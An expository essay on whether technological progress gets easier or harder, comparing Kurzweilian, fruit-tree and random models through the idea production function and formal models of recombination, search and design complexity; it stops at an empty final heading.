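# Does technological progress get easier, harder or neither? The Kurzweilian, fruit-tree and random models

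## Three models of how hard the next advance is

Technological progress is growth in what people can make and do with a given amount of labour, materials and energy. Economists regard it as the main source of the rise in living standards since the industrial revolution. In *Draft for comment*, an essay on the economics of ideas, Jason Crawford recounts that output per worker in the United States more than doubled between 1909 and 1949, and that the economist Robert Solow attributed 87.5% of that increase to technical improvement and the rest to extra machinery and buildings.

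Inventors, firms and governments spend time and money looking for improvements, and people who study technological progress disagree about whether the search gets easier or harder as technology accumulates. An engineer today has far better tools than an engineer of 1900 and many more components to combine, but earlier engineers have already taken the obvious opportunities. Forecasts of future technology depend heavily on which of these effects is larger, because the same research budget could buy much more progress in 2050 than it does now, or much less.

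In March 2021, L Rudolf L, who writes the blog Strata of the World, sorted the possible answers into three models in the essay *Technological progress*.

In the *Kurzweilian model*, named after the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, a larger technological base makes the next technology easier to invent, so a graph of almost any technical quantity bends upwards.

In the *fruit-tree model*, inventors pick the low-hanging fruit first, so later advances are harder. L Rudolf L thinks the case for it is strongest in science, where a discovery such as the physics that falling apples reveal can be made only once. He is less sure about technology, because inventors often combine existing parts, and each new part adds to the possible combinations. For instance, progress in aircraft alone may be slow, but lightweight computers made drones possible. Economists had proposed models of why technology in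 particular should behave like a fruit tree, although he had not seen any. Crawford mentions one by Samuel Kortum from 1997, in which a new invention has value only if it beats the best existing one. Crawford also mentions the "burden of knowledge", the idea that researchers must study longer and specialise more narrowly as knowledge grows.

In the *random model*, the difficulty of the next advance follows no general trend. The technology that exists at a given time puts some inventions within reach, and the number varies for no systematic reason. In the middle of the twentieth century, television, cars, passenger aircraft, nuclear weapons, the contraceptive pill and rockets were all improving and spreading at once. In L Rudolf L's interpretation, medieval times included long periods when no big invention was within reach.

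### The technium

A single picture holds all three. J. Storrs Hall, an engineer and the author of *Where Is My Flying Car?*, imagines a space with very many dimensions in which every point is a possible technology. Existing technology occupies a region of that space, which Hall calls the *technium*, and the region spreads outwards over terrain that is easy in some directions and hard in others. (Hall borrowed the word. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, had coined it for the whole interdependent mass of human inventions, as Jeannette Cooperman describes in *The Technium, and how Kevin Kelly Changed His Mind* (2023).)

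On steep ground, a small advance takes a great deal of work. Airliners got close to the speed of sound and then stopped getting faster, because flying beyond it economically is difficult. L Rudolf L calls this part of the map the "aviation cliffs". In a valley, advances take comparatively little work, as in computing, where one advance followed another once engineers had learned to make transistors smaller and smaller. In the Kurzweilian model, the ground gets easier the further out the technium spreads. In the fruit-tree model it gets steeper, and in the random model cliffs and valleys appear in no order.

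Hall favours the random model. He also speculates that the sizes of the valleys follow Zipf's law, under which the second largest is about half the size of the largest, the third about a third, and so on. That would matter a good deal for forecasting, because a few valleys would account for much of progress, and the average rate of progress over past decades would mostly depend on whether one of those valleys was open.

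People also alter the terrain, so L Rudolf L adds walls, such as the restrictions on nuclear power, and stairs, such as the German subsidies that helped solar power mature. Hall thinks walls explain most of the slowdown that many observers see after 1970. As Derek Sivers's notes on Hall's *Where Is My Flying Car?* put it, progress "has not run out of fruit; it has hit a glass ceiling". L Rudolf L gives walls less weight. His "very rough guess" is that over a decade or so the natural terrain has at least several times the effect of the walls and stairs. Nobody has measured this, but the distinction matters because a wall can make an easy advance look hard.

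He moved from a somewhat Kurzweilian view towards the random model because the debate about stagnation had made him less confident that history fits an accelerating curve. Seeing no clear pattern, he preferred the model that does not require one. This is a reasonable way to assign probabilities, but it is weak evidence about the world. He adds that the choice between the Kurzweilian and random models may be "largely academic" for the next century if valleys as large as AI and nanotechnology exist.

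### Technologies as sets of prerequisites

L Rudolf L also half-jokingly sketches a more general model that includes the other three as special cases. In it, each technology is a set of prerequisite technologies, and only some sets are "sensible", meaning that the combination does something useful. A function gives the effort needed to get from the known technologies to a new one, and this effort is infinite if any prerequisite is missing.

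The Kurzweilian model needs two conditions. The share of combinations that are sensible must not shrink as the number of known technologies grows, and costs must not rise too quickly as technologies become more complex. The first condition matters because a shrinking share can cancel the gain from having more technologies to combine. Ten known technologies make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so if one pair in ten is sensible, doubling the number of technologies raises the number of sensible inventions from about 4 to 19. If the sensible share falls to one in fifty over the same interval, the number stays at about 4.

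In the fruit-tree model, more complex technologies are harder to develop, and as technology advances, a smaller share of the possible combinations may make sense. In the random model, difficulty has no trend, and much of the progress comes when somebody finds a *key technology*, the last missing prerequisite for many others. L Rudolf L asks whether anyone has drawn up a dependency tree of real technologies across many industries. Such a tree would be the obvious data for testing the models.

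The sketch leaves out that inventors tend to try the easiest combinations first rather than choosing at random. This makes the remaining combinations harder on average, but each success may also make new, easy ones possible. Whether progress gets easier or harder therefore depends on how quickly inventors use up easy opportunities compared with how quickly new ones appear. Neither the number of combinations nor the ease of those currently available determines this alone.

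### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's own claim is broader than the model named after him. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and describes several processes that together speed it up. One is positive feedback, in which people use the methods from one stage to create the next, as when computer-aided design shortens the work of designing computers. Firms also spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Finally, any particular method, or *paradigm*, follows an S-shaped curve of slow start, rapid growth and levelling off. When inventors exhaust one paradigm, they shift to another. He plots 49 computing machines from across the twentieth century and counts integrated circuits as the fifth paradigm in computing.

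Of these processes, only the feedback directly affects how hard the next advance is. More spending speeds up progress even if each advance is as hard as ever. When one paradigm's curve flattens, a defender of the law can always point to the paradigm that replaces it, so no single technology can refute the law. It has to be judged on technology as a whole.

Kurzweil put some of this into equations in a sidebar. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V. Knowledge therefore grows exponentially, by a constant percentage every year. But his data seemed to show that percentage rising, so he added spending on computation, N, which grows exponentially at a rate of its own, and let knowledge accumulate in proportion to N × V. The correct solution to these equations is a double exponential,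 the same form as the curve he fitted to the data, although the solution printed in the sidebar simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², which accelerates more gently. All of the extra acceleration comes from N, so in Kurzweil's own equations a 10% improvement needs the same effort at every stage.

His most famous number comes from a separate premise, that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. From this he concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate prevailing in 2000. The total depends on how one counts within each decade. If a whole decade counts at the rate reached by its end, the first contributes 10 × 2 = 20 years, the next 40, and the last 10,240, and the sum is 20,460. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is the area under the curve:

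(10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

Counting each decade at its closing rate also reproduces Kurzweil's statement that a century of progress will take only 25 calendar years. The first decade contributes 20 years of progress at the present rate, the second contributes 40, and the next five years, at eight times the present rate, contribute another 40. With smooth doubling, a century of progress takes about 30 years. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, a talk on the same theme, he equates the whole twentieth century with about 20 years of progress at the current rate. Closing-rate counting gives 19.98 years, and smooth doubling gives 14.4. The 2001 essay equates the twentieth century with 25 years.

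These discrepancies barely affect the argument. By either method, the twenty-first century has 1,024 times as much progress as the twentieth, or ten doublings. Kurzweil adds that the acceleration is itself accelerating, which would raise the totals. The argument's weak point is its premise, because a "year of progress" can be measured only against somebody's list of paradigm shifts. In the talk, Kurzweil concedes that the rate of these shifts is harder to measure than the price of computing.

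### Difficulty and speed

The three models differ on how difficulty changes, where difficulty means the research effort needed for one more advance of a given size. Speed is the number of such advances per year. People often confuse the two in public arguments about stagnation.

The link between them is a piece of accounting, which Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, place at the start of their paper:

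growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Research productivity is the proportional improvement per unit of effort, so it falls when difficulty rises. If it halves while the number of researchers doubles, output keeps growing at the same exponential rate, and someone who looks only at output can't tell that each step now takes twice the work. If effort triples instead, progress speeds up even though each step is harder.

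Crawford argues that writers on both sides of the stagnation debate leave out the effort term. Some treat rising difficulty as a sufficient explanation for slow growth, while others deny that difficulty is rising because they do not accept that slow growth is natural. He also points out that if rising difficulty were the only force at work, progress should have been fastest in prehistory, when all the fruit was still on the tree. It was extremely slow, presumably because there were few people to look, and they had poor tools and little time to spare.

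So we can't establish the Kurzweilian model just by showing that progress has accelerated, or the fruit-tree model just by showing that it has slowed. Any test of the models must measure effort as well as results.

### The idea production function

Economists combine the two in an equation called the *idea production function*. In the form due to Charles Jones (1995), which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use as the basis of their survey of estimation methods, it reads:

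growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

- **A** is the level of technology. For a single technology this might be transistors per chip or the yield of a crop. For a whole economy it is usually total factor productivity (TFP), the output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain.
- **S** is research effort: researchers, money or computing power.
- **θ** (theta) sets the scale, that is, how productive research is in this field before the other terms come in.
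- **λ** (lambda) expresses how well extra parallel effort adds up. At 1, twice the researchers give twice the growth. At 0.5 it takes four times the researchers to double growth, because people partly duplicate each other's work.
- **β** (beta) expresses how fast proportional improvements get harder as technology advances. Positive means harder, zero means constant, negative means easier.

Paul Romer's 1990 growth model corresponds to β = 0 and λ = 1, so a constant number of researchers produces exponential growth at a constant rate forever. Romer chose this form partly for mathematical convenience and said that whether opportunities were petering out was an empirical question. Jones pointed out that the number of American scientists and engineers in research had risen about fivefold between 1950 and 1987 while growth had not risen comparably, and he relaxed the restrictions on β and λ so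 that their values could be estimated from data.

The growth of A depends heavily on β. For example, if effort is constant, A starts at 1 and growth starts at 10% a year, then A = (1 + 0.1βt)^(1/β) after t years, or e^(0.1t) when β is zero.

| β | A after 10 years | Growth rate in year 10 | A after 19 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 5.0% | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 6.7% | 3.8 |
| 0 | 2.72 | 10.0% | 6.7 |
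| −0.5 | 4.00 | 20.0% | 400 |

With β = −0.5, A becomes infinite in year 20. No real technology does that, so the equation must stop holding before then, when something it omits, such as energy, materials or time for experiments, runs short. The rows are similar at first, though. After ten years, the results for β = 1 and β = 0.5 differ by an eighth, which measurement error could easily hide in real data, and the explosive case is only about 50% larger than the exponential one.

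When β is positive, the equation implies that steady growth in A requires growing effort. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of S. (Economists write this ratio as r, and it becomes important when AI systems do the research.) With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, keeping A growing at 10% a year requires 5% more effort every year. If the number of researchers stops growing, progress slows, even though β has not changed.

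### Absolute and proportional yardsticks

Difficulty is defined for an advance "of a stated size", so whether advances get easier or harder can depend on how size is measured. In the row with β = 0.5, again at constant effort, going from A = 1 to A = 2 takes 8.3 years, from 2 to 3 takes 6.4, and from 3 to 4 takes 5.4. Measured in equal absolute steps, progress gets easier, as in the Kurzweilian model. But doubling A from 1 to 2 takes 8.3 years, from 2 to 4 takes 11.7, and from 4 to 8 takes 16.6, so the same record fits the fruit-tree model when steps are proportional.

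For every β between 0 and 1, a fixed percentage improvement gets harder as A grows, while a fixed absolute improvement gets easier. With λ = 1, the effort needed varies as A^β for the percentage improvement and as A^(β−1) for the absolute one. Both get harder when β is above 1 and easier when it is below 0. Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 0.2 for the density of computer chips, which means that each doubling takes more research than the last while each additional transistor takes less. For the American economy as a whole they estimate 3.4, which means that both percentage and absolute improvements get harder.

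Bloom and colleagues count ideas as proportional improvements. They call this "just a convenient definition" and suggest that a more accurate title for their paper would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Crawford illustrates why the definition puzzles newcomers with a firm whose five salespeople each close $1 million of sales a year. A year later the firm has ten salespeople, each still closing $1 million. Sales have doubled, as they did the year before, so growth per salesperson has halved, but a sales manager would find it absurd to hear that the staff had become half as productive. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, also asks why this specification should be the benchmark.

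There are still decent reasons to measure progress proportionally. An idea that cuts costs by 1% is worth more in a large economy than in a small one, and people usually describe living standards in percentages. Kurzweil remarks that innovations in computing tend to multiply performance by some factor, since a better circuit and a better processor design each multiply the effect of the other. That makes the proportional measure the fairer one for his own claim. His sidebar model, with β = 0, shows constant difficulty by that measure, and falling difficulty only when progress is measured in absolute terms.

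Some quantities need a different scale. Erdil and colleagues advise using whichever of a series X, its logarithm or its exponential should eventually grow exponentially when research effort does. If life expectancy rises linearly while medical research grows exponentially, the exponential of life expectancy is the natural choice for A, and using percentage growth in life expectancy would exaggerate how fast medicine is getting harder.

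The answer also depends on how broadly one defines "a technology". Crawford (2020) argues that any technology, defined narrowly enough, follows an S-curve and saturates, and that growth over centuries comes from many such curves layered on one another. Electricity grew rapidly from the 1880s and levelled off once the grid reached nearly everyone, and talent moved elsewhere. He quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen's view that a new field such as computer science opens new orchards. Progress could therefore get harder within each field, as in the fruit-tree model, without getting harder overall, provided new fields keep appearing. Bloom and colleagues measure the whole economy as well as single products for this reason, since the steady invention of new product lines would show up only in the economy-wide data.

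### The random model in the same terms

The Kurzweilian and fruit-tree models each fix the sign of β. In the random model, θ jumps, so a value of β fitted to one period fails in the next, because a key technology has suddenly made further advances easier or technology as a whole has reached a point where they are suddenly harder.

The random model is the best of the three only if jumps supply a large part of total progress and earlier data don't help predict their timing or size. Ordinary noise is not enough. Erdil and colleagues use the example of the open-source chess program Stockfish, whose record shows small fluctuations around an upward drift and then a clear jump in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. Standard statistical models can handle all of these features, and a single jump is compatible with a stable β before and after it.

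The random model is the hardest of the three to test, because an analyst who may change θ at will can fit any history. Evidence against it therefore has to come from regularity, such as a single value of β that keeps predicting progress across decades or many separate fields. Poor data can also look like randomness. Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure of research effort fits the results significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0). An unstable estimate may then reflect a bad count of researchers more than real variation in how hard advances are.

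With the yardstick stated and the effort term in place, the models make different predictions:

| | Kurzweilian model | Fruit-tree model | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort per advance | Falls as technology grows: β below 0 for proportional steps, below 1 for absolute steps | Rises as technology grows: β above 0 for proportional steps, above 1 for absolute steps | Moves up and down with no lasting trend; no stable β |
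| Output at constant effort | Steps of the stated size come faster and faster | Steps of the stated size come more and more slowly | Bursts and flat stretches in no particular order |
| Timing of major inventions | Gaps shorten, even without more researchers | Gaps lengthen unless effort grows fast enough to compensate | Clusters after a key technology, with gaps of unpredictable length between them |
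| Trust in past trends | Acceleration continues, so projecting the current rate gives dates that are too late | A trend lasts only while effort keeps growing as it did; if effort levels off, projected dates are too early | A trend is a fair guide inside one valley and a poor guide to where the valley ends or the next one begins |

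## Mathematical models and simulations of invention

In the idea production function, β measures how quickly advances get harder, but nothing in the function implies that β should be positive, zero or negative. Economists, physicists and biologists have tried to derive its sign from simpler assumptions about how inventors search and what they find. Their models give different results because they start from different assumptions, and in several cases a single assumption that seems harmless determines the result.

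### Recombination

The argument that invention gets easier starts from the number of ways to combine existing components. An inventor with n components can make n(n−1)/2 pairs, or 2^n combinations if any number of components may be used. One more component adds only n new pairs, but it doubles the number of combinations, because each old combination can be made with or without the new component.

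| Components | Pairs | Combinations of any size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 780 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 80 | 3,160 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2021) recounts Paul Romer's observation that the ingredients of a children's chemistry set make more combinations than there are atoms in the universe. He also recounts that the economist George Akerlof replied, at an early seminar, by asking whether most of those combinations weren't like chicken ice cream.

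A large number of possible inventions does not by itself make the next one easier to find. Suppose that one combination in a thousand is useful and that a researcher tests a hundred a year, chosen at random. She will find something useful about once every ten years, whether a million combinations remain or a trillion. With so many combinations, inventors are unlikely to run out of things to try, but invention gets easier only if they choose combinations better or test them faster, or if the useful share rises.

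Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) based a model of economic growth on this kind of counting. Weitzman compared research to crossing existing plant varieties at an agricultural station to breed better ones. In his model, old ideas are the raw material for new ones. But he concluded that growth is ultimately limited more by our capacity to process an abundance of potential ideas into usable form than by our capacity to generate them.

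For example, a breeding station with 1,000 varieties could make 499,500 different crosses. If its staff can grow and assess 1,000 crosses a year, they already have about 500 years of work, and another 1,000 varieties would add nothing to next year's results. Progress then depends on research effort, measured here by how many crosses the staff can assess. If a fixed share of crosses succeeds, a constant staff produces the same number of new varieties every year. When A is the number of varieties, this corresponds to β = 1 in the idea production function. Each new variety takes as much effort as the last, but each percentage increase in the number of varieties takes more. Jones finds it somewhat disappointing that combinations have so little influence on the growth rate in Weitzman's model.

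### The adjacent possible

Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, calls everything that lies one step from what already exists the *adjacent possible*. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, analyse an equation for how a growing stock of objects expands into it. (TAP stands for "theory of the adjacent possible".) The objects may be inventions, species or molecules:

M(t+1) = (1 − μ) × M(t) + Σ αᵢ × C(M(t), i), summed from i = 2 to M(t)

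M(t) is the number of objects at step t, and μ is the share that disappears at each step. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects out of M, and αᵢ is the fraction of those combinations that yields a new object.

If every combination works and nothing disappears, two objects become 3, then 7, then 127, and then about 10³⁸. Smaller values of α delay this explosion but don't prevent it. With α at 0.01 for combinations of every size, the number of objects grows slowly until it explodes at step 85. With α at 0.0001, it explodes at step 7,800. This happens because each new object at least doubles the number of combinations, which at least halves the wait for the next object. If the first wait is 100 steps, the second is at most 50 and the third at most 25, so the total wait stays below 200 steps no matter how many objects are added.

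Cortês and colleagues also modelled large combinations as harder to achieve than small ones. When each additional component cuts the success rate by a factor of ten, the explosion comes after 18 steps instead of 5, and with a factor of a thousand it comes after 1,392. Obsolescence can stop the process only if it is strong enough from the beginning. For two initial objects and an α of 0.01, a loss of 0.5% per step balances the gains. At 0.499% the number of objects still explodes, at step 504, and at 1% all the objects die out. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) derives the same kind of finite-time explosion for a continuous version of the equation, and cites work in which the ageing of elements prevents it in some cases.

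The TAP equation has no term for research effort. Every combination is tried at every step, so the number of trials rises from 1 to 4 to 120 and then to about 10³⁸ without anyone having to carry them out. Even if inventors could combine only two objects at a time, the growth rate would be roughly proportional to M, which corresponds to a β of −1. Difficulty therefore falls because the model assumes that testing requires no resources, an assumption that Weitzman dropped. Cortês and colleagues suggest a version in which the number of inventors limits how many inventions they can generate and test, but leave it for future work. The equation also counts every object equally, so a new design of spinning top adds as much to M as the transistor.

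In one variant, most new objects are modifications of a single existing object, and combinations are very rare. With a modification rate of 1% per step and a combination rate of one in a million, the number of objects grows at a steady 1% for about 200 steps. When it reaches about 17, combinations overtake modifications and the number explodes. Cortês and colleagues stress that the exponential stretch gives essentially no warning of this. An observer who fitted β to the first 200 steps would correctly get zero, but would badly mispredict the growth that follows.

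### Beating the best existing technique

L Rudolf L, on Strata of the World, left open why technology should behave like a fruit tree. Samuel Kortum's search model, from *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), offers a reason. Kortum wanted to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold. In his model, each new idea is a random draw from a distribution of possible techniques, and every success raises the standard the next one has to beat.

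Suppose an engineer tests alloys one at a time, and the strength of each is an independent draw from the same distribution. The first alloy is a record by default, and the second beats it with probability 1/2. The nth alloy sets a record with probability 1/n, because the strongest of the first n alloys is equally likely to be any one of them. This holds for any continuous distribution. The expected number of records after n tests is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or about ln(n) + 0.58.

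| Alloys tested | Chance that the latest is a record | Expected records so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 7.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 14.4 |

Each tenfold increase in testing adds about 2.3 records. After n tests, the engineer has an even chance of doing another n without an improvement. To keep setting records at a constant rate, she would have to increase the cumulative number of tests exponentially, which would require an exponentially growing staff.

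How much each record improves on the last depends on the shape of the distribution. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), an earlier version of the work, shows that a steady flow of records gives steady exponential growth only if the distribution is Pareto, meaning that the chance of exceeding a value q falls as q^(−k). With k = 2, a draw that beats the record has a one-in-four chance of at least doubling it, whether the record is 10 or 10,000. For any k, the value of the best technique rises as the cumulative number of draws to the power 1/k, and β equals k.

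Firms in the model keep paying for research because the economy is growing. A better technique takes longer to find, but its owner sells to a larger market, and in equilibrium the value of a patent rises as fast as the cost of finding a patentable technique.

The model depends on two assumptions that a defender of the Kurzweilian view would reject. One is that the distribution of undiscovered techniques never changes, so a success teaches researchers nothing about where to look next. Kortum says that he left such spillovers out for simplicity, not because he thought them unimportant, and that the model could let successes shift the distribution upwards. But *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* points out that very strong spillovers would have prevented the fall in patents per researcher in the United States.

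The search model's other assumption is that the list of products is fixed. The first technique for a new product has no incumbent to beat, so the count of draws restarts at 1 whenever inventors open a new product line. L Rudolf L's drones are an example. When lightweight computers arrived, aircraft designers faced a high standard, but somebody building a small camera drone had few rivals. The model therefore gives a good reason to expect difficulty to rise within a product line, but a weaker reason to expect it to rise for technology as a whole.

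Kortum's model also had a mixed fit to the data. When he chose parameters to match the growth of research employment and productivity, the model predicted that research would take a larger share of the economy's resources than it actually did. When he instead used a parameter from econometric studies of research and productivity, the model could match the actual share, but industrial research then accounted for only 10–20% of productivity growth.

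In 2009, the economist Benjamin Jones described another way invention can get harder, the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, inventors study longer, which leaves less time for research, and specialize more narrowly, so they need larger teams to produce the same invention. In patent records, Jones found that inventors were getting older by the time of their first patent, working in larger teams and becoming less likely to change fields.

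Researchers who reach the frontier of their field at 25 and work until 60 have 35 productive years. If they reach it at 30, they have 30, and society must train about 17% more researchers to get the same number of research years, even if ideas have not become harder to find. But a field becomes quicker to master when one new theory replaces ten old ones, or when researchers can use a tool without understanding it in detail. If such simplifications arrive as fast as new knowledge, the burden of learning stops growing.

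### Combinations that must beat a record

Charles Jones put the recombination argument and the search argument into one model. In it, a cookbook contains all K = 2^N recipes that can be made from N ingredients. As in Kortum's model, the value of each recipe is an independent draw from a fixed distribution, and people use only the best recipe. Research means adding new ingredients to the cookbook and evaluating the recipes they make possible.

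Jones shows that the best value found so far, Z, rises in such a way that

K × (chance that a new draw exceeds Z)

has an average of about 1. With a million recipes in the cookbook, the best one sits near the point that only one draw in a million exceeds. For a given distribution, this rule says how good the best recipe will be.

For example, if the chance of exceeding a value x is e^(−x), the rule gives Z = ln(K), which is 0.69 × N. Ten ingredients make about a thousand recipes, and the best has a value of about 6.9. Twenty ingredients make about a million, with a best value of 13.9, and forty make about a trillion, with 27.7. Doubling the number of ingredients doubles the value of the best recipe, so if the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, so does productivity. If the number of recipes grew by 2% a year, the best value would rise by about 0.02 every year, and its growth rate would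 fall towards zero.

The result depends on how quickly the upper tail of the distribution thins out:

| Distribution of recipe values | Number of recipes grows exponentially | Number of ingredients grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto (thick tail) | Exponential growth | Explosive growth |
| Lognormal | Growth rate falls towards zero | Growth rate keeps rising |
| Normal or exponential (thin tail) | Growth rate falls towards zero | Exponential growth |
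| Gompertz (very thin tail) | Growth rate falls towards zero, fastest of all | Equal absolute steps, so the growth rate falls towards zero |

The lognormal row shows how sensitive these models are to the assumed distribution of recipe values. Growth is exponential if the values follow a normal distribution, but it accelerates without limit if their logarithms do. The two assumptions look similar, and an economist choosing between them would need data on the very best recipes, most of which nobody has tried yet.

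Jones's model is often a fruit-tree model, despite recombination. The number of new ingredients evaluated each year depends on research effort and on N^φ, where φ measures how far past work helps (above 0) or hinders (below 0). For a family of thin-tailed distributions in which the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x^b), the equations reduce to the idea production function with β = b × (1 − φ). Jones assumes that φ is below 1, so β is positive and percentage improvements get harder. Equal absolute improvements can still get easier, as they do when b = 1 and φ = 0.5, which makes β 0.5. Each new ingredient doubles the cookbook, which is just enough to offset the thin tail.

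Jones can reproduce the constant difficulty of Romer's model with a fixed number of draws a year from a fixed distribution, but only if the distribution has a bizarrely thick tail. With one such distribution, the best of four draws has a better than one-in-five chance of exceeding 60 million. He treats this as an illustration of the method, not a realistic account of growth. Falling difficulty would require an even stranger distribution, so a believer in the Kurzweilian model should look for the cause in the search process instead. For example, researchers might be able to evaluate more and more possibilities each year, or discoveries might improve the whole distribution.

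Jones already assumes that the search improves a good deal. The twenty-first ingredient adds about a million new recipes to the cookbook, the forty-first adds about a trillion, and a researcher must evaluate them all. Weitzman thought this need to evaluate ideas was the decisive limit. Jones replies that bad ideas take almost no time to discard, as when chess grandmasters sort through enormous numbers of possible moves and often find the best one. Only the truly new ideas need serious work, and in the simplest version of his model their number per researcher is constant.

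The reply plausibly describes research, but it doesn't fit well with the model's assumption that recipe values are independent. A cook can reject chicken ice cream without tasting it because she knows what similar dishes taste like. In the model, knowing the value of one recipe reveals nothing about the value of similar ones. Jones suggests correlation between recipes as an extension to explore, and expects his results to hold if the correlation falls off quickly. It is less clear that they would hold if the correlation were strong enough for researchers to reject a trillion recipes without evaluating them.

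Jones also keeps the growth of ingredients separate from the discovery of recipes. If each good recipe became an ingredient, the number of recipes could grow as a tower of exponents, much as in the TAP equation. Jones sets this aside because he thinks evaluation is the real limit. His model produces ordinary exponential growth and Kauffman's produces an explosion mostly because the two modellers make different assumptions about the capacity to evaluate recipes.

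Jones and Kortum make different predictions about how many valuable ideas people will find. In Kortum's model, a constant number of records each year is enough for exponential growth, because each is a proportional improvement. In Jones's model, a typical record is only slightly better than the last, so exponential growth needs an exponentially rising number of records. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which is consistent with Kortum's model. By 2019, as Jones reports, they received 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Between 1950 and 1990, before the largest legal changes, patenting fell in only 8 of 129 technology classes. The growth in patenting favours Jones's model if a patent still represents the same amount of invention, which he admits is uncertain.

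### Stepping stones and bottlenecks

In the models so far, progress is smooth when averaged over many products. The random model still lacks an explanation for long flat stretches and sudden bursts. One possible explanation is that an invention becomes reachable only after several others have been made.

In 2006, the economist W. Brian Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak simulated invention with logic circuits. Their program started with a very simple circuit, wired copies together at random and kept any result that met a need on a list, such as adding two binary digits. It then used the circuits it had kept as parts for later ones. The program eventually built circuits that add eight-digit binary numbers. Such an adder has 16 input digits and 9 output digits. There are about 10^177,554 functions with that many inputs and outputs, so blind search would never have found it. When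 Arthur and Polak removed the simpler needs from the list, the complicated circuits did not appear.

This result supports the idea of a key technology, and also part of the Kurzweilian model, since a larger stock of parts made complex circuits possible. However, the timing depends on the list of needs, which the experimenters wrote. If useful intermediate steps are common in the real world, recombination will keep producing complex inventions, but if they are rare, inventors may take a long time to reach a valuable one.

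The economists Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen studied such gaps in 2005 with a *percolation model*, named after the physics of liquid seeping through porous rock. They represent technology as a grid in which each column is a line of technology and each row is a level of performance. Each cell is randomly set as possible or impossible to discover. Inventors search near the best cells they have reached, and a discovery becomes usable only when a chain of discovered cells connects it to the bottom of the grid. Occasionally, one discovery connects a whole cluster of previously discovered cells, and performance jumps.

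Every cell on the grid is equally likely to be possible, so the terrain gets neither easier nor harder, yet advances come in bursts of very unequal size. On a large square grid, if fewer than about 59% of cells are possible, every chain ends somewhere and progress stops. Slightly above this percolation threshold, a path upwards always exists, but inventors may have to make long detours through neighbouring technologies. The model is a fair formal counterpart of Hall's technium and has the same drawback, because nobody knows how to measure the share of cells that are possible.

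McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, locate the bottlenecks inside a technology. They treat a product as a set of components, each with a cost. At each attempt, an engineer redesigns one component, which gives new random costs to that component and those that depend on it. The engineer keeps the change only if it lowers their total cost.

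If a technology has a single component, and each attempt at a new design draws its cost uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the expected cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t). The probability that a new design is cheaper than the current one equals the current cost, and a cheaper design halves the cost on average. Each improvement therefore saves the same percentage on average but takes about twice as many attempts as the one before.

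Links between components make this worse. If every change affects a group of three, all three new costs have to be low at the same time, so when costs halve, the chance of a further improvement falls to an eighth of what it was. In general, cost is proportional to the number of attempts raised to the power −1/(γd), where d is the size of the group and γ measures how hard single components are to improve. Written as an idea production function for performance per unit of cost, this gives β = γd. When γd is 3, each doubling of attempts cuts cost by about 20%. Real products often show a similar fall, but for each doubling of cumulative production rather than of attempts at improvement. The total number of components does not affect the long-run rate.

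Real components differ in how many others they affect. A component can improve whenever an engineer redesigns it or another component it depends on, so its rate of improvement depends on the easiest of these redesigns. In the long run, the whole technology improves only as fast as its slowest component. In one simulated design, four components were equally slow to improve, and total cost fell smoothly because their improvements averaged out. In another, a single component was much slower to improve than the others and came to dominate total cost. That component's cost stayed flat for long periods, then dropped sharply when a redesign attempt succeeded.

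That second design matters for testing the random model because its cost changes in irregular steps, and someone who saw only one run might conclude that difficulty had no trend. Yet the long-run exponent is as fixed as in the smooth design, and the average over many runs shows it clearly. An erratic record for one technology is therefore weak evidence against the fruit-tree model.

The same reasoning might explain why some regions of the technium are valleys and others are cliffs. In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, Basnet and Magee (2016) try to explain why technologies improve exponentially but at rates ranging from 3% to 65% a year. They attribute the exponential shape to the recombination of ideas, and the differences in rate to interactions between components and to how performance changes with size. They draw on the engineer Daniel Whitney's argument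 that machines that carry power cannot be as modular as computer chips. An engine's parts have to match one another, often serve several purposes at once to save weight, and produce side effects such as waste heat, so changing one part disturbs the rest more than it would in a chip.

Basnet and Magee also argue that recombination can continue only if science keeps supplying new basic ideas, and that technology helps science in turn by providing better instruments, as when better lens grinding gave astronomers better telescopes. This feedback could make progress easier in a way that a fixed set of components does not allow. Their improvement rates are per year, though, so a fast rate may reflect heavy research spending as well as a design that is easy to improve. The links between components are also hard to measure. McNerney and colleagues note that an engineer can describe a car as a few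 large systems or as thousands of parts, and the two descriptions will generally give different values for the design's complexity.

### Choosing the assumptions

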